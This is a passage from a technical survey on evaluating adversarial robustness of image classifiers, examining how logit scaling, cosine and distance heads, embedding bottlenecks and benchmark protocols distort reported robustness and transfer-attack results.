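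A simpler alternative is the margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the true one. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies its gradient by ten, which leaves the signs unchanged unless the numbers become too small or too large for the computer to store. At any scale, both losses also depend mainly on the largest wrong logit among the wrong classes, so they avoid nearly equal weights.

AutoAttack uses both the cross-entropy and DLR losses in case one of them fails. Its four attacks are:

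- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses the logits but no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. The scale of the logits was only one of several causes.

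The choice of loss matters even on average. Across the 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss.

A scale-invariant loss can't correct a gradient that is misleading for another reason. One network in the evaluation had a discontinuous activation function, so small changes to the image made its internal values jump. Its accuracy was 32.34% under the targeted DLR attack but 20.44% under Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients.

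In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replace the logits with cosines in the attack's loss. When they multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, the results of ordinary PGD changed considerably, while those of the cosine attack stayed stable.

The proof that this gradient can't vanish assumes a scale of 1, but the attack's scale is adjustable, and setting it too high would bring back the rounding problem. If the target has a linear head with offsets or class vectors of unequal length, the cosines also define a slightly different classifier. Any examples the attack finds must therefore be tested on the original network.

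### GAIRAT and logits that were too small

Rescaling exposed the opposite problem in geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT). This method gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, estimating how close each image is by counting the PGD steps needed to change the predicted label. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a GAIRAT network after multiplying its logits by ten. They did the same for networks from ordinary adversarial training and "friendly" adversarial training, which uses weaker adversarial examples.

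The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. PGD-20 has 20 steps, while PGD+ has 40 steps and five random starting points.

| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

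Under PGD-20, GAIRAT appears to be 7 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training. When each network is judged by the strongest attack in its row, GAIRAT comes last, 2.8 points behind. Using the multiplied logits for all three networks would be just as misleading, because it makes the other two look far more robust than they are.

The unscaled figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, while Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT themselves, so part of its drop could reflect differences between the original and retrained networks. But they also tested scaling factors from 0.01 to 100 on their retrained network. The attack was strongest at a factor of 10 for GAIRAT and at 1 for the other methods.

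Hitaj and colleagues suggest that multiplying the logits by ten restored the gradient, citing Croce and Hein's rescaling test. But that test divided the logits, and larger logits normally make rounding worse. More likely, GAIRAT's logits were close together, so the cross-entropy gradient gave similar weights to all the wrong classes. Multiplying by ten would have focused the attack on the wrong class with the highest logit.

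According to Hitaj and colleagues, even 200 very small PGD steps hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, because each step followed the same poorly weighted gradient. They didn't run AutoAttack on this network, and 43.27% is only an upper bound.

### Hypersphere embedding

Pang and colleagues added a cosine head to adversarial training and called the method hypersphere embedding. During training, they subtracted a margin $m$ from the true class's cosine before computing the loss, so the network had to separate the classes by a larger angle. On CIFAR-10 they used a scale of $s=15$ and a margin of $m=0.2$. Their standard PGD evaluation applied neither to the network's output, so the logits were between −1 and 1.

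In this case, the gradient gives nearly equal weights to all the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues checked for such a problem by also attacking the training loss, with its scale and margin. This lowered the PGD-20 accuracy of the network with hypersphere embedding from 59.36% to 55.25%. Its gain over ordinary adversarial training (53.97%) shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. With 500 steps, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9.

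Testing the parts of the method separately gives similar evidence. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 54.46% when only the embedding was normalised, 53.93% when only the class vectors were, and 58.95% when both were. Only normalising both confines the logits to the range from −1 to 1, so the gain of more than four points could come largely from a weaker attack. Pang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with the scaled loss, which would have settled the question.

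They also combined hypersphere embedding with two other adversarial training methods, ALP and TRADES, which train a network to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version. The table compares the gain under PGD-20 with the gain under the strongest attack they report for each network.

| Training method | PGD-20, without → with hypersphere embedding | Strongest reported attack, without → with |
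|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 53.97% → 59.36% | 51.23% → 52.54% |
| ALP | 52.29% → 57.69% | 49.55% → 48.64% |
| TRADES | 56.48% → 62.02% | 53.58% → 53.50% |

PGD-20 shows a gain of about 5.4 points in every row. Under the strongest attacks, one network keeps a gain of 1.3 points and the other two do slightly worse than before. The results for ALP and TRADES don't include attacks on the scaled training loss, which might have lowered them further.

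The AutoAttack results are consistent with a small real gain from hypersphere embedding, but don't establish one. Pang and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 53.16% for a WideResNet-34-10 and 53.74% for a WideResNet-34-20, but give no AutoAttack results for the same networks without hypersphere embedding. Croce and Hein tested adversarially trained networks with the same two architectures and obtained 44.04% and 53.42%. The apparent gain is 9.1 points for the narrower network and 0.3 for the wider one. The training settings differed between the papers, and this could easily account for most of the gap in the narrower network.

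On ImageNet, hypersphere embedding raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 from 32.13% to 40.22%. If this attack also used unscaled cosines, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have made its weights even closer to equal. The main paper reports no attack on the scaled loss for this dataset, so the 8-point gain is weaker evidence than the smaller gain on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two angle-based training penalties to the method, and any gain from them would also need to be checked with an attack on the scaled loss.

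### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

A related defence, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, failed much more clearly. Pang and an overlapping group of researchers also published it in 2020. It gives each class a fixed centre in the embedding space, with the centres as far apart as possible. Training pulls every embedding towards the centre of its class, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

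Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained with this loss, using a budget of 8/255.

| Result | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 57.07% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 0.00% | 43.50% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% |
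| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 43.48% |

For the network without adversarial training, the result ranged from 89.48% to zero depending on the attack. Square Attack uses no gradients but did far better than the cross-entropy attack, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

Large differences between logits could explain the masking. If the logits are negative squared distances and two centres are 15 units apart, an image at one centre has a logit of 0 for its own class and −225 for the other. This difference is far larger than the roughly 100 at which single precision underflows. Croce and Hein don't trace the failure to this cause, but the success of the scale-invariant loss is consistent with it.

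The 43.48% for the adversarially trained network doesn't show that the centre loss helped. Adversarial training alone gives substantial robustness, and Croce and Hein didn't evaluate a network of the same architecture with only adversarial training.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) independently defeated the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen defences, including this one, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. For the centre loss, they changed the attack's objective and how they optimised it. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had already included attacks designed for their own defence, so an attack labelled "adaptive" can still be too weak. Because no single strategy worked on all thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues argue that automated tests can't replace attacks designed for a particular defence.

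### Distance heads in 2026

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) argues that a head based on Euclidean distance is inherently more robust than a linear one. In the opening experiment, Wang replaces the linear head of a ResNet-34 with a distance head and trains it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Under Auto-PGD, the linear version's accuracy collapses at very small budgets, while the distance version's stays high. The Max-Mahalanobis network appeared just as robust under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it had no robustness.

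The form of a plain distance head can't explain the difference. Such a head predicts the class whose centre $c_k$ is nearest to the embedding, and expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\|h-c_k\|^2 = 2c_k\cdot h - \|c_k\|^2 - \|h\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the prediction. The remaining terms form a linear head with class vectors $2c_k$ and offsets $-\|c_k\|^2$. Every distance head with fixed centres therefore makes the same predictions as a linear head on the same embedding. Any real difference in robustness between two trained networks must come from what they learned, while the attack is responsible for a difference that appears only in the measurements.

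In the theoretical argument, Wang considers how much a small change to the embedding alters a logit relative to the logit's original size. But this relative change doesn't determine whether the prediction changes. Adding 10 to every logit would make the relative changes much smaller without changing any predictions. Wang acknowledges that the analysis concerns individual logits and leaves open the effect on the final prediction.

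The proposed method is more complicated than a plain distance head. It keeps a running average of each class's embeddings and computes temporary centres from the current batch, using the linear head's predictions to assign each image to a class. A learned layer combines the two kinds of centre, and the model predicts the class with the nearest combined centre. Wang added this to eleven published models that had already gone through adversarial training, then trained only the new classifier parts on adversarial examples for one or two passes through the data. Wang found that robust accuracy rose in every case, by 0.4 to 5.6 points.

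The main ablation uses one of these models on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255.

| Head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain distance head | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Full method with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

Replacing the linear head with a plain distance head lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points. Wang reports a 4.6-point gain from a plain distance head on CIFAR-100, but under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the attack most likely to fail because of scale. Wang also doesn't mention including the offsets $-\|c_k\|^2$ that an inner-product head needs to match a distance head, so the last row, which seems to favour distances over inner products, may not be a fair comparison.

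The full method is hard to attack directly because a small change to an image can switch its assigned class, which changes the temporary centres abruptly. Wang recognises that ordinary gradient attacks would overestimate robustness here and computes adversarial examples on two substitute models. One is the network with its linear head, and the other is a smoother version of the method in which each image contributes to every class centre in proportion to its predicted probabilities. Wang tests the resulting examples on the real model, also runs Square Attack on it, and reports the lowest accuracy.

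This is a serious attempt at a fair test, but it isn't equally strong for both heads. When the target has a linear head, Auto-PGD uses the target's own gradients. When it has the new head, the gradient-based examples have to transfer from a substitute model, and the only direct attack is Square Attack. The new head could score higher because the attacks on it are weaker.

The tests are also lighter than standard AutoAttack. They include both the cross-entropy and DLR losses, but use 40 steps instead of 100 and leave out FAB. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang used 2,500 test images, a quarter of the set, so a gain of 0.4 points is only ten images.

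An attacker could avoid the jumps by holding the centres fixed for a few steps. The head is then equivalent to a linear one, so PGD with a scale-invariant loss would have a usable gradient. The attacker could then recompute the centres and repeat from the perturbed images. Because each prediction depends on the other images in the batch, the test would have to specify which images the attacker can change. Until somebody runs this attack, it is unclear whether the gains come from a better classifier, a harder optimisation problem for the attacker, or both.

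## Cosine heads and added embedding layers in transfer comparisons

A badly scaled head can make a network look robust to attacks that use its own gradients. A transfer attack uses only the source model's gradients, so the effect of a cosine head depends on whether the source or the target model has it.

### Heads on the source and on the target

The source model's head affects the gradients used to make the adversarial images, so it can change every perturbation. The target model's head only affects how the target classifies the finished images.

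Decision-equivalent targets predict the same class for every image, perturbed or not, so their transfer rates on the same adversarial examples must be identical. The eligible images must also be the same, because eligibility depends only on predictions. A simple test of the experiment is therefore to multiply a target's logits by ten. If its transfer rate changes, there is a mistake in the experiment. Perhaps someone recomputed the attack for each version or processed the images differently.

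Every target with a cosine head predicts the same class for every image as a version with a linear head that has no offsets and uses the same class vectors scaled to length 1. Running both versions on one saved set of adversarial images takes little time and needs no retraining.

Source models that predict the same classes can produce different adversarial perturbations. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Logit Margin Matters* with targeted attacks on ImageNet networks. They divided the source model's logits by a constant $T$ before computing the cross-entropy loss, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

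With two classes, the gradient's weight is the probability of the non-target class, $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the target class's lead in logits, or margin. At a margin of 10, this weight is about 0.00005. Dividing the logits by $T=5$ reduces the margin to 2 and raises the weight to 0.12. In attacks on 50 images through a ResNet-50, the margin stopped growing after a few iterations with ordinary cross-entropy but kept growing with $T=5$ or $T=20$. Weng and colleagues report that attacks with rescaled logits also transferred better.

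They attribute the improvement to larger gradients, but a plain PGD step uses only the gradient's signs. Gradient size could still matter through momentum, a running sum of past gradients that most targeted attacks include. If an attack adds the gradients without rescaling them, large early gradients can outweigh later ones. Dividing the logits also changes the balance between the wrong classes, which can change the signs directly.

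Weng and colleagues also tried maximising the cosine between the embedding and the target class's vector, ignoring the other classes. This attack uses part of a cosine head, although the source was trained with a linear head, and it improved transfer further. Cosines therefore don't always weaken a source. The near-equal weights described for unscaled cosines arise when the cosines enter a cross-entropy loss, and maximising the cosine directly involves no such weights.

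The best rescaling depends on the source network. According to *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), $T=5$ suits ResNet-50 and $T=10$ suits DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 does better when the attack divides its logits by the gap between the two largest. A comparison that uses the same loss for every source can therefore favour the network whose logit scale happens to suit that loss.

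### What an added embedding layer changes

Researchers sometimes insert a layer between the backbone (the main body of the network) and the head, often to get an embedding of a chosen size. Adding this layer can introduce several other changes.

| Change | Possible effect on transfer |
|---|---|
| Dimension | With fewer dimensions than classes, the class vectors can't all be at right angles |
| Normalisation | The logits have a different scale, which changes attacks computed on this model |
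| Class vectors | Equal lengths and missing offsets can change predictions |
| Training loss | A loss with a margin or a distance can teach the backbone different features |
| Clean accuracy | Different images become eligible |
| Parameter count | The model can fit more, or less, of the training data |

The parameter count is often the least important of these. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 100 classes, a linear head without bias terms has 204,800 weights. Inserting a 128-dimensional layer brings the total to 274,944, an increase of about 70,000 in a network with more than 20 million parameters.

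If the added layer is linear and nothing separates it from a linear head, the two can be merged. With layer weights $B$ and head weights $W$,

$$z = W(Bh) = (WB)h.$$

Merging the added layer $B$ and the head $W$ into a single head $WB$ gives the same logits and, apart from rounding, the same gradients, so it shouldn't change the results whether the model is the source or the target. Any difference from an ordinary network comes from training with the extra layer or from the layer's width, since a layer with $m$ outputs limits the rank of $WB$ to at most $m$. Normalising the embedding between $B$ and $W$ also leaves the predictions unchanged if the head has no offsets, but it changes the gradients, so only the results with the model as the target are certain to stay the same.

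The width of an added layer can greatly affect clean accuracy. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, added a linear layer to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.1% with ten outputs and 57.6% with two. If a study counted every misclassified image as a successful transfer, the narrower network would have a transfer rate of about 42% before any attack. Narrowing the layer had much less effect on a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 97.2% with ten outputs to 94.5% with two.

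### A two-by-two experiment

None of the transfer studies cited so far revised a result after removing a cosine head, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a study finds that adversarial examples made on backbone A transfer better than those made on backbone B, but A had a linear head and B had a cosine head.

To find the cause, researchers could train both backbones with both heads and attack all four networks. They would then test each network's adversarial examples on two targets that share a third backbone but have different heads. The table gives transfer rates on the same eligible images.

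| Source backbone | Source head | Cross-entropy attack, linear target | Cross-entropy attack, cosine target | Margin-loss attack, linear target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linear | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| A | Cosine | 42% | 40% | 60% |
| B | Linear | 61% | 58% | 62% |
| B | Cosine | 41% | 39% | 61% |

The original study compared 60% with 41% and credited backbone A with a 19-point advantage. When both sources have the same kind of head, the backbones differ by one point. Changing the source's head lowers the transfer rate to the linear target by 18 points for A and 20 for B. Changing the target's head changes the rate by two or three points.

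The last column helps explain why the source's head matters. With the margin loss, which doesn't depend on a suitable logit scale, the cosine sources do almost as well as the linear ones. The cosine networks therefore have transferable weaknesses that the cross-entropy attack missed. If the gap had stayed near 20 points, the more likely cause would be that training with a cosine head had changed the backbone. Training also varies with the random seed, so interpreting differences of a few points requires several networks for each combination.

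The effect of the target's head can depend on the source, so averages over the grid can be misleading. In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) measured an example of this using output codes. A network with an ordinary one-hot code learns to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Kim and colleagues replaced this code with 2,000-dimensional random vectors at right angles to each other, one per class, and predicted the class with the nearest vector. The vectors all have the same length, so the nearest one is also at the smallest angle. The network therefore makes the same predictions as a cosine head with fixed class vectors, although they trained it with a squared-error loss.

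They trained two small architectures, A and C, on MNIST with each code, and all four networks reached about 99% clean accuracy. The table gives the target's accuracy under one-step attacks with a budget of 0.2, so a higher number means worse transfer.

| Source → target architecture | Source's code | One-hot target | Orthogonal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | One-hot | 30.1% | 94.3% |
| A → C | Orthogonal | 83.6% | 87.5% |
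| C → A | One-hot | 56.8% | 92.5% |
| C → A | Orthogonal | 95.5% | 82.9% |

With one-hot sources, orthogonal codes appear to protect the target well, raising its accuracy by 64 and 36 points. With orthogonal sources, the gain is only 4 points in one direction, and in the other the orthogonal target does 13 points worse than the one-hot target. An experiment with only one-hot sources would not have shown this difference.

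Kim and colleagues attribute the results to gradient alignment. For networks with architecture A, they found that the signs of the input gradients had a correlation of 0.35 between two one-hot networks, 0.08 between two orthogonal networks, and 0.02 between a one-hot and an orthogonal network. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also found that the cosine similarity of gradients predicted transfer almost perfectly, in a comparison of several versions of one defence.

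But the orthogonal networks also produced weaker attacks. They kept accuracies of 54.9% and 70.5% when attacked through their own gradients, compared with 34.9% and 22.5% for the one-hot networks. Some examples from orthogonal sources may have failed to transfer because they didn't fool the source. Measuring transfer only for examples that fooled the source would separate this explanation from poor alignment. The training loss and output length also differed between the codes, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

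### Attacks on the embedding

An attacker can also leave the pixels unchanged, perturb the embedding, and pass it to the rest of the network. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call this a representation-space attack in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* and show that it can fail to transfer even between networks that compute exactly the same function.

Their proof starts with a network $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a second network can use the embedding $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^\top w$. The two matrices cancel:

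$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The networks give the same output for every image, so any pixel perturbation that fools one also fools the other. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the embedding changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. The two changes can differ greatly because the same coordinates have different meanings in each embedding.

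If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the strongest attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. It moves the second network's output in the intended direction only half the time. The standard deviation of this effect is $1/\sqrt{H}$ of the effect on the first network, where $H$ is the number of embedding dimensions. For a ResNet-18, which has 512, that is about 4%. A near-zero transfer rate for embedding attacks is therefore not evidence that two models have different weaknesses to changed images.

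Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. For each attack, they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another class. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the networks used to find them. Perturbations of inner layers transferred far less, although those of the first layer sometimes worked, perhaps because the networks' embeddings had not yet diverged much by that layer.

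Gupta and colleagues used pixel budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 64 levels, eight times the usual 8. The experiment therefore supports the contrast between the two kinds of attack, but provides little evidence about transfer rates at ordinary budgets. They also acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

Representation-space attacks can transfer between models whose embeddings are already aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the versions' internal vectors was above 0.9, and attacks on the vectors that represent the input text transferred consistently. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and these attacks mostly failed. Researchers comparing embedding attacks therefore need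 to state whether the models started from the same weights.

### Class vectors shared between models

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, can classify images without training on the labels. CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of [class name]" for each class, then chooses the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is a cosine head whose class vectors come from text, so two image encoders that use the same text embeddings have identical class vectors by design.

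Shared class vectors could raise transfer by aligning the models' gradients. If the class vectors have length 1, the direction in embedding space that raises class $i$'s score relative to class $y$'s is roughly $w_i - w_y$ in both models. The part parallel to the embedding has no effect on the cosines. To turn this direction into a pixel perturbation, the attack multiplies it by the encoder's own derivatives:

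$$J_F^\top(w_i-w_y) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G^\top(w_i-w_y)$$

$J_F$ and $J_G$ describe how each model's embedding responds to small pixel changes. The perturbations are similar only if the encoders respond in similar ways. Training both towards the same class vectors might encourage this but doesn't guarantee it.

The rotation argument also suggests that the models don't need the same coordinates. Rotating an encoder's output and its class vectors together doesn't change how the model classifies images, so the angles between the class vectors should matter more than their exact values. Text embeddings fix these angles, and may put "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck" in every model that uses them.

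Researchers could test this by training three groups of encoders from scratch and attacking all of them with examples from one source:

- The first group uses the source's text embeddings.
- The second uses a rotated copy, which has the same angles but different coordinates.
- The third uses the original embeddings but assigns them to the wrong class names, so the angles between particular classes change.

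If the angles cause the extra transfer, the extra transfer should be about equal in the groups with original and rotated embeddings and lower in the group with shuffled names. All three groups need similar clean accuracy, because a difference in accuracy would be another confound.

Comparing existing CLIP models would be less informative because many of them start from the same trained encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues, for example, fine-tune CLIP so that the embedding of a perturbed image stays close to the original model's embedding of the clean image. A high transfer rate between two such models could come from their shared starting weights, even if shared class vectors had no effect.

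### A bottleneck layer for studying superposition

Stevinson and colleagues added their embedding layer to control the angles between class vectors. They study superposition, in which a network represents more features than its embedding has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. They propose that adversarial attacks exploit this interference, and that attacks transfer when models arrange their features similarly.

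The head's class vectors were treated as the features because most features inside a network have no known labels. A linear layer with $m$ outputs before the head acts as a bottleneck. When $m$ is smaller than the number of classes $k$, some class vectors must overlap.

They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the true label after any perturbation. For a linear network with encoder $W_e$, the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that most helps class $k$ overtake class $j$ is proportional to

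$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When $m=k$, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true label.

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. Attacks transferred between independently trained models in 5% of cases when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when classes appeared in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Stronger correlations also made the models' class vectors more alike, which could explain the increase in transfer. But the correlations also changed the data, which may have made the targets easier to fool in general. Training models on the same data while forcing their class vectors into different arrangements would separate these explanations.

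In 2026, another team replicated the artificial experiments and confirmed the main trends. It also ran the code released by the original researchers. The table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2.

| Bottleneck width, $m$ | Classes per dimension, $k/m$ | Paper | Released code | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.0% | 34.3% | 50.4% |
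| 2 | 4 | 11.1% | 11.4% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls as more classes share each dimension, except for a small rise in the released code's results at $m=5$. Individual values can differ considerably between the released code and the replication. With two classes per dimension and $m=5$, the released code gives 97.0% and the replication 70.5%. The replicators attribute their lower results at $m=5$ to a stronger PGD attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which the paper describes but the released code lacks. They also trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think explains their higher robustness at $m=2$.

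These differences affect a secondary claim by Stevinson and colleagues that a wider bottleneck improves robustness when the number of classes per dimension stays the same. In the replication, widening the bottleneck from $m=2$ to $m=5$ lowered robust accuracy by 9 points at two classes per dimension, barely changed it at three, and raised it by 11 points at four.

The replicators also found an even closer match between PGD and the theoretical perturbation than the original experiment did, with cosine similarities of 1.00 after rounding. They let PGD keep improving each perturbation, and believe that the original experiment stopped at the first changed prediction. The original baseline was random directions, which have a similarity near zero, but most of them don't fool the network. When the replicators kept only those that did, the average similarity was 0.64 for six classes in two dimensions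 and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Fooling the network therefore accounts for part of the match, but far from all of it.

### How far the result carries to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained image classifiers with bottlenecks of different widths. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit and compared this with the pattern predicted from the class vectors. For CIFAR-10 vision transformers, the average correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

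Some of the correlation in two dimensions is unavoidable. To a first approximation, an attack moves the embedding by a vector $u$ and changes class $c$'s logit by $w_c\cdot u$. The predicted change is $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ the new one. If ten class vectors of equal length are evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation over all classes is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $w_t-w_s$. The reported average overlap between class vectors is 0.61, the same value that even spacing would give.

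A successful attack normally has to raise $t$'s logit relative to $s$'s, so this angle must be less than 90 degrees. If the angle were otherwise random, its cosine would average about 0.64. Stevinson and colleagues left classes $s$ and $t$ out of their correlation, which would change this figure somewhat. The measured 0.89 is higher than 0.64, which is a fairer baseline than zero.

Another experiment tested whether a narrow bottleneck makes networks fragile simply by reducing their capacity. The table compares accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 to accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. The last column is accuracy under PGD divided by clean accuracy.

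| Bottleneck width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD | Share of clean accuracy kept under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is low at every bottleneck width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. But reducing the overlap between class vectors didn't make the network robust either. A bottleneck as wide as the number of classes eliminated adversarial examples in the artificial task, but in the vision transformer it left accuracy under attack at 13.8%, a smaller share of clean accuracy than the network kept with the narrowest bottleneck. Most of the vulnerability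 must therefore have another source, which could include superposition in earlier layers.

Other controls support the narrower claim that class vectors influence the attacks. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolutions or attention, showed the same trend with bottleneck width. ResNet-50's clean accuracy barely changed, so lower accuracy can't explain the trend.

A similar pattern appeared without an added layer when Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the embedding effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. However, the correlation was 0.14 at a weight decay of 0.1, the setting in their other image experiments, so an unmodified network with that setting showed little of the predicted pattern.

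Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also found that superposition increases vulnerability in small artificial models. The increase wasn't steady, and vulnerability dropped when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. They note that no method exists for controlling superposition throughout a real network, so in ResNet-18 they could only test the reverse effect, and found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition. The bottleneck gives researchers more control, but only over the class vectors at the end of the network.

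The idea that attacks transfer because networks arrange their class vectors similarly has the least support in image models. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with different seeds had similar arrangements, but Stevinson and colleagues did not report transfer rates between them. The similarity also disappeared when training started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and a larger image collection. The class vectors were then about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. If shared arrangements cause transfer, attacks should transfer less easily between these pretrained networks than between those trained from scratch, but nobody seems to have tested this.

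## Protocol choices that change transfer results

Two studies can rank the same attacks differently even if no test image has a copy in the training data and every model has the same kind of head. Results also depend on how much computation each attack uses, how much it may change an image, which source models it uses and what counts as success. Some of these choices raise or lower every transfer rate, while others change which attack transfers best.

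### Equal numbers of input copies

Many transfer attacks alter the image before computing a gradient, so the perturbation relies less on details of one source model. Diverse Input (DI), from 2019, randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size. Variance Tuning (VT), from 2021, uses gradients from copies with added random noise. Averaging the gradients from several altered copies at each step takes more computation but usually improves transfer.

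Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. They noticed that the papers introducing several newer attacks used many copies for the new attack but only one for older ones. They then attacked a ResNet-50 using an Inception-v3 source and changed only the number of copies. VT led DI by 68.62% to 65.38% when VT used 20 copies and DI used one, but DI led by 76.46% to 68.62% when both used 20.

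DI and another 2019 attack, TI, which shifts the image, did best of five such attacks whenever all five used the same number of copies. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to more varied inputs, measuring variety by how much each alteration changes the model's top logit. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because VT scores lower on this measure than SI, an attack that rescales pixel values, yet VT transferred better to all four undefended targets.

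The number of attack steps can also change how attacks rank. Momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other attacks needed more steps. One momentum attack, NI, beat the basic version only in the early steps. A ten-step limit therefore favours attacks that converge quickly.

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues ranks two of these attacks, DI and Admix, in the opposite order to Zhao and colleagues. Admix blends in a little of another image. Both studies used a ResNet-50 source, an Inception-v3 target and a budget of 16/255. DI led by 69.8% to 53.4% in Zhao and colleagues' study, but Admix led by 67.7% to 57.1% in the newer benchmark. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies and removed any borrowed techniques. The newer benchmark adds momentum to both attacks, stops after ten steps and doesn't report equalising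 the copies. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

### Weak baselines and misleading averages

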